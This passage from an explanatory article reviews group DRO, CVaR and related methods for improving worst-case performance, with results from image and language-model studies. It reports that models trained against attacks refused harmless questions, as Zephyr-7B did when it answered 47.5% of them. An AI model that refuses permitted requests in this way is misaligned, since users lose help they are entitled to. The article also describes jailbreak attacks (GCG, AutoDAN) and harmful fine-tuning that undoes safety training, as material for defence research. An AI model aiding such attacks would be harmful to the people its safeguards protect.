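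| Second model | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.365 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so it favours the first model. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group, and CVaR training minimises the average loss over a set fraction of examples with the highest losses. Both favour the second model.

Before each update, adversarial training alters the example to raise the model's loss, then trains the model on the altered version. The usual method still averages these losses, so it improves mean accuracy under attack but may leave accuracy low for a small group. *Worst-class adversarial training*, a method for image classifiers, instead computes the loss under attack separately for each class of image and concentrates on the worst class.

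CVaR training with a 25% tail uses only about eight examples from a batch of 32 for each update, which makes the updates noisier. The method also needs graded losses, because the tail average of right-or-wrong scores depends only on their overall mean. The worst examples may also be ones that nobody wants the model to learn, as Oren and colleagues found with garbled sentences.

### Raising the weight of the worst group

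Group DRO works as a loop. It gives each group a weight, measures each group's loss, raises the weights of the groups with high losses, and updates the model using the new weights. In a simplified version that measures all the groups at every step, the rule is:

new weight of a group = old weight × exp(step size × group's loss), divided by the total over all groups

The next table applies this rule to the four-topic test from earlier, with invented losses, equal starting weights and a step size of 0.5.

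| Topic | Weight in ordinary training | Loss | Weight after one step | Weight after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 60% | 0.2 | 20.6% | 6.0% |
| Science | 25% | 0.3 | 21.6% | 7.7% |
| Law | 10% | 0.5 | 23.9% | 12.8% |
| Medicine | 5% | 1.2 | 33.9% | 73.5% |

The losses in the table are fixed to show the direction of the change. In real training, the loss on medicine falls as the model trains more on it, and the weights then shift towards whichever topic now has the highest loss.

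In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa and colleagues developed a version of this loop for large models. They found that an earlier version by Oren and colleagues, which picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. They fixed this by changing the group weights gradually, and training took less than 5% longer than usual. Developers need group labels for the training data, but not to use the finished model.

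A simpler method is to fix the weights in advance, for example by sampling every group equally often. This can fail because some groups are harder to learn. It can also fail because sometimes no fixed weights select the model with the lowest worst-group loss. Suppose a developer can choose between three models, whose losses on two groups are 0 and 1, 1 and 0, and 0.6 and 0.6. If the first group has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the models' weighted losses are 1 − w, w and 0.6. One of the first two is always 0.5 or less, so no choice of w selects the third model. Group DRO does select it, because its worst loss is 0.6 and the others' is 1.

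### When the training data show no weak group

Group DRO did not work well at first on large models. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on the Waterbirds photographs and two other datasets with a misleading cue. In CelebA, the model has to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, it has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so the rare group is sentences that contain such a word but do follow.

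With ordinary training, the models got at least 99.9% of the training examples right in every group. On new examples, their worst-group accuracy was 60.0% on Waterbirds, 41.1% on CelebA and 65.7% on MultiNLI. Group DRO could do little about this, because it gives more weight to groups with high training loss, and no group had high training loss. Worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1% on CelebA and rose by 0.7 points on MultiNLI. The paper describes group DRO's results as similar to those of ordinary training on all three datasets, although worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 76.9%.

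The remedy was *regularisation*, which stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried a strong penalty on large parameters and, separately, stopping training early. On Waterbirds, regularisation helped the worst group only when combined with group DRO.

| Waterbirds, new images | Ordinary training: mean | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: mean | Group DRO: worst group |
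|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

A regularised model has to get some training examples wrong. Ordinary training lets those errors fall on the rare group, where they lower the average least, and worst-group accuracy drops from 60.0% to 6.7%. Group DRO prevents this. On MultiNLI, early stopping with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 77.7%, but a stronger penalty did not help.

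Small groups still lost more accuracy than large ones between training and testing. With the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C / √n to the loss of a group with n training examples, where C is a constant the developer tunes. With C = 2, which worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 images and 0.06 to that of a group of 1,000, which shifts training weight toward the smaller group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and mean accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

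The fairest measure of the loss in mean accuracy comes from a comparison in which the researchers tuned each method separately. "Equal sampling" is the method with fixed weights.

| Dataset | Ordinary: mean | Equal sampling: mean | Group DRO: mean | Ordinary: worst group | Equal sampling: worst group | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
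| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered mean accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Equal sampling raised worst-group accuracy almost as much on the two image datasets, with a similar or smaller drop in mean accuracy, but on MultiNLI it lowered both.

Whether group DRO is worth the 3.5-point drop in average accuracy depends on the mix of requests. Suppose the worst Waterbirds group is the smallest one, waterbirds on land, which makes up 1.2% of the training images. Ordinary training then gives 63.7% accuracy on that group and about 97.4% on everything else, compared with at least 91.4% and about 93.5% for group DRO. Group DRO is more accurate overall once that group makes up more than about 12% of requests. An attacker who can choose the photographs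 will push the share far higher, though none of these tests involved an attack.

### An attack that adversarial training left open

Adversarial training of language models used to be very slow because an algorithm had to search for harmful wordings one word at a time. Newer methods take much less computation because they alter the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. One method, CAT, also trains on harmless requests so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Another, CAPO, uses no harmless requests and instead penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. A third, MixAT, combines altered embeddings with some attacks made of real words.

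All three methods average the losses over the training prompts. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose WARDEN, which instead uses a weighted average that gives more weight to the prompts on which the attack works best. Each prompt's weight is proportional to exp(loss / T), where T controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose nine prompts have a loss of 1 and a tenth has a loss of 3. With T = 10, the tenth prompt gets 12% of the weight, slightly more than the 10% it would get if all were weighted equally. With T = 1, it gets 45%. WARDEN can learn T during training or recalculate it at every step, within a limit on how unequal the weights may become. CVaR training, by contrast, ignores every prompt whose loss falls below a cutoff.

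The researchers tested four small open-weight models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. They tried the requests directly, with jailbreaks written by people, and with two automated attacks (AutoDAN and GCG). They also asked 40 harmless questions. The table gives some of the results, using the version of WARDEN that recalculates T. Lower is better in every column except the last.

| Model and training | Direct request | Human jailbreaks | AutoDAN | GCG | Mean attack success | Harmless questions answered |
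|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no defence | 80% | 77.5% | 95% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 32.5% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 67.5% | 29% | 25% | 55% | 44.1% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO with WARDEN | 32.5% | 7.5% | 15% | 27.5% | 20.6% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 25% | 13% | 30% | 22.5% | 22.6% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO with WARDEN | 17.5% | 8.5% | 17.5% | 5% | 12.1% | 47.5% |

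The second row shows that a low mean attack success rate can hide a weakness to one attack. CAT reduced the mean rate on Mistral-7B from 85% to 10%, but GCG still succeeded on 13 of the 40 requests. The rate of safe responses was therefore 90% on average but 67.5% under GCG, the most damaging attack. On Llama-2-7B, GCG had a 32.5% success rate against both the undefended model and a retrained CAT model.

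For CAPO, WARDEN lowered both the mean attack success rate and the success rate of the worst attack. On Mistral-7B, the most successful attack fell from 67.5% to 32.5%, with almost no loss on harmless questions. On Zephyr-7B, the share of harmless questions answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5% (from 39 questions to 19). Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points, so a developer who checked only accuracy on knowledge questions would have missed nearly all of the loss. The paper names Llama-3-8B as its main example of excessive refusal, but the share of harmless questions answered fell more on Zephyr-7B.

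Adding WARDEN to MixAT reduced mean attack success on Llama-3-8B from 3.1% to 1.25% and raised the share of harmless questions answered from 90% to 100%. But the test used only 40 requests, so one request changes a single attack's success rate by 2.5 points, and the choice of baseline can determine whether WARDEN appears to help. The published CAT model for Llama-3-8B had a mean attack success rate of 1.25%. A copy that the researchers retrained had 6.25%, because GCG succeeded on nine requests instead of one. WARDEN's 4.5% is better than the copy's rate but worse than the published model's, though the published model also refused more harmless questions.

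The reweighting also has to be tuned. When the researchers kept the setting that controls sharpness fixed, mean attack success on Mistral-7B was 53.6%, worse than the 44.1% for CAPO without reweighting. Letting the weights become too unequal also reduced the benefit, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overemphasis on a few difficult prompts. They present WARDEN as a way to fix the vulnerable tail, but their scores are averages over prompts for each attack, so they can't show whether the same few requests still succeed after training.

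### Groups made from the model's own failures

Group DRO needs groups, and a developer may not know which ones to choose. One option is to make a group of the examples a model fails on. This is legitimate in training as long as the developer evaluates the model on other data, but it isn't legitimate in a test.

*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) used this approach against *harmful fine-tuning*. Some companies let customers train a model further on their own data, and a customer can include harmful examples that undo the model's safety training. Unlike a jailbreak, this attack changes the model itself, so the attacker can then make harmful requests in plain words.

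To find the vulnerable examples, the researchers staged such an attack by further training a safety-trained model on ordinary instructions mixed with 10% harmful data. The safety examples it began to answer harmfully formed the vulnerable group, and the rest formed a second group. The researchers then repeated the safety training with group DRO, sampling more often from whichever group was doing worse. To imitate the later attack, they also shifted the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most worsened performance on the group.

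After harmful fine-tuning on four different tasks, the share of harmful responses from Llama 2 averaged 34.5% with standard safety training and 24.8% with the new method. Three earlier defences scored between 31.3% and 34.8%. Average accuracy on the customers' tasks was 56.2% with standard training and 56.8% with the new method, so it had no visible cost there. Further tests on one task, judging film reviews, separate the parts of the method:

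| Safety training | Harmful responses | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 91.0% |
| New method without groups | 26.4% | 90.1% |
| New method, vulnerable group only | 29.3% | 90.2% |
| New method, groups sampled by fixed weights | 28.6% | 90.4% |
| Full method | 20.0% | 91.0% |

About half of the improvement came without groups, and adding groups produced the rest. Training only on the vulnerable examples was worse than not using groups, so the other examples were still needed. Chen and colleagues give no separate test score for the vulnerable kind of request, so their result shows that attention to the tail in training improved an average in testing, but doesn't establish that performance on the tail improved.

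Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, regroup mathematics problems during training by how often the model has recently solved them. In reinforcement learning, the model tries each problem several times and learns from the attempts that succeed. One of their methods gives more weight to groups with high average loss. Using the average instead of the total prevents a large group of easy problems from outweighing a small group of hard ones. Another method keeps the weights equal but varies how many attempts each group gets, within a fixed total.

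The baseline for both methods was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that treats all problems alike, and the tests used three sizes of the Qwen3 model. Performance was measured by pass@8, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in eight tries. The weighting method improved pass@8 by 9% to 13% in relative terms, and the method that varied the number of attempts improved it by 9% to 11%. A 10% relative gain on a score of 40% would be four points. Pass@8 is almost the opposite of worst-of-k, and it could rise while the model remained unreliable on every hard problem. The training and the benchmarks used ordinary mathematics problems, not adversarial ones.

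Reinforcement learning is also limited in how much it can improve accuracy on the hardest problems in the tail. GRPO scores each attempt against the average of the other attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. With four attempts and a 50% chance of success on each, some will succeed and others fail 87.5% of the time. With a 2% chance, this happens only about 8% of the time. Giving a problem more weight doesn't help if the model never solves it, and more attempts help only if one succeeds.

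### Training on many wordings

A developer can also keep the ordinary objective but train the model on several wordings of each task. This gives no extra weight to the worst wording, so it isn't guaranteed to improve tail performance, but Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) found in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* that it usually does.

They trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from kinds of task not in the training data. For each test dataset, they recorded the average score over all wordings and the score under the worst one. The scores measure overlap with a reference answer and run from 0 to 1. The table compares training on one wording per dataset with training on all wordings in random order.

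| Model | Mean, one wording | Mean, many wordings | Worst wording, one | Worst wording, many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.514 | 0.554 | 0.308 | 0.406 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.634 | 0.668 | 0.416 | 0.485 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.479 | 0.531 | 0.210 | 0.310 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.639 | 0.642 | 0.519 | 0.458 |

For the first three models, both scores rose, and the worst-wording score rose about twice as much as the mean. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean rose slightly while the worst-wording score fell six points, a loss that a developer who checked only the mean would have missed. That model already had the best worst-wording score of the four, and Sadrieh and Štefánik suggest that it had less to gain.

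Some of the improvement in the small models came from longer training, because adding wordings also adds training examples. When the researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B for five rounds on a single wording, its worst score rose from 0.308 to 0.354, which is nearly half of the gain in the table.

The order of the examples also mattered. Llama-3.2-1B's worst score was 0.363 when each batch used only one wording, compared with 0.310 for random order. The researchers found that different wordings would change 57% to 64% of the model's parameters in conflicting directions, and they argue that mixed batches force a compromise between these updates. But putting all the wordings of an example into one batch gave an even higher worst score of 0.379, so conflict between updates can't be the whole explanation.

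Two more elaborate methods, PPCL and CoIN, add a second objective. PPCL penalises a model for giving different answers to different wordings, and CoIN trains it to form similar internal representations of equivalent prompts. Both largely achieved these aims on data like the training data, but the effect mostly disappeared on new tasks, and neither was reliably better than simple training on many wordings. Sagawa and colleagues had found a similar problem with group DRO, which met its objective in training but still performed poorly on the worst group in testing. Under every method, the gap between the best and worst wordings remained between 40% and 57% of performance, even though the wordings were ordinary and had not been chosen to make a model fail.

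### Does a better tail have to cost average accuracy?

If ordinary training finds the model with the lowest possible average loss on the training data, a method that picks a different model of the same kind to improve the tail can at best match that average. This does not determine what happens in practice, because accuracy is not the same as loss, training seldom finds the best possible model, and results on new data can differ from those on the training data.

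On Waterbirds, whether group DRO lowers the mean depends on the baseline. When both methods used the strong penalty, group DRO had a higher mean than ordinary training (96.6% against 95.7%) and far higher worst-group accuracy. But a developer who cared only about the mean would not have used the strong penalty, because ordinary training reached 97.3% without it. Compared with that baseline, group DRO was 24.6 points better on the worst group and 0.7 points worse on the mean. A claim that tail training does not lower the mean should be tested against the best model that ordinary training can produce.

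Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, claim that their method achieves robustness "without a performance tax". It builds on training in which a model competes against its own responses. The model writes a response to a prompt, a second model estimates the probability that people would prefer it to a competing response, and training raises the average of these probabilities. The researchers replaced the average with measures that emphasise the competitors against which the response does worst. One is CVaR, and another, *entropic risk*, uses exponential weights much as WARDEN does. A response that wins narrowly against every competitor then scores higher than one that wins easily against some and loses badly to others.

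Training focused on the worst outcomes across competing responses to the same prompt, while the evaluation focused on the worst outcomes across prompts. A response succeeded only if one model rated it better than the opponent's and another rated it safer. Each prompt's score was the success rate against eight opponents, and the final score was the average for the worst quarter of prompts. The table gives the change in that final score, in percentage points, compared with training on the same kind of game for the average outcome.

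| Training measure | Random prompts | Safety and preference conflict | Most severe harms | Low-severity harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic, weaker | +2.1 | +3.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| Entropic, stronger | +6.6 | +6.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 |
| Entropic, different algorithm | +6.3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −4.7 |
| CVaR, 25% | +6.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| CVaR, 12.5% | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

The stronger entropic version supports the claim best. It improved the tail on all four sets of prompts, and other published figures imply that its mean did not fall. On random prompts, the worst-quarter score rose by 6.6 points, and its ratio to the mean rose from 55.6% to 61.9%. The mean could have fallen only if it had started above 100%, which is impossible. The same calculation rules out a fall on the other three sets.

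The other versions are less convincing. The paper says that its methods improve the tail consistently, but seven of the 20 changes are negative. It also says that the largest gains came where safety and preference conflict, but the average gain is 2.2 points on those prompts and 4.7 on random ones. However, the version with a different algorithm did better than its own average-trained counterpart on the worst eighth of prompts in all four sets. Training for a narrower tail did not produce better tail scores either. On the worst eighth of random prompts, the version trained with 12.5% CVaR scored 30.8%, and the version trained with 25% CVaR scored 36.8%.

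Sample size is a bigger problem. The tables come from 100 samples, so the worst quarter holds 25 prompts and the worst eighth only 12 or 13. If the change between models has a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts, its average over 25 prompts has a standard error of four points. Only the four largest gains in the table are more than one and a half times that error. For the worst eighth of random prompts, Horwitz and colleagues report 27.1 ± 12.3 for the average-trained model and 37.1 ± 9.5 for the stronger entropic one. The ten-point gap is smaller than the 12.3-point margin on the first figure.

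Some of the new method's measured gain in the tail may also come from less noise instead of better answers to hard prompts. Noise lowers measured tail scores, and the new method made responses much more consistent, with between a fifth and a third of the original model's variance. Users may value that consistency, but it is a different benefit. The split-sample method described earlier could separate the two effects.

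The same limits apply to the mean. Horwitz and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in how often judges preferred the new models' responses. With 100 prompts and one comparison on each, the standard error of an 80% win rate is four points, so a loss of two or three points could easily go undetected. Their results are compatible with no loss, and also with a loss as large as the one Sagawa and colleagues measured.

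The evidence suggests that training for the tail often lowers the mean, but not always. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, mean accuracy fell on all three datasets, though the drop was small compared with the gain in the worst group. Training on many wordings raised both the tail and the mean in three of four models, probably because training on one wording had left room to improve both. For chatbots trained to resist attacks, the main drawback may be refusals of harmless requests, as with Zephyr-7B, rather than lower accuracy. Developers will see that drawback only if the mean includes such requests.

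Of the language-model studies here, only the one on WARDEN tested its models on adversarial prompts, and it used 40 requests. A larger test is needed to show whether tail training helps under attack. With the same standard deviation of 20 points, the tail would need about 180 prompts for a three-point change to reach two standard errors. The full test would then need more than 700 adversarial prompts, each with enough attempts to rank it reliably.
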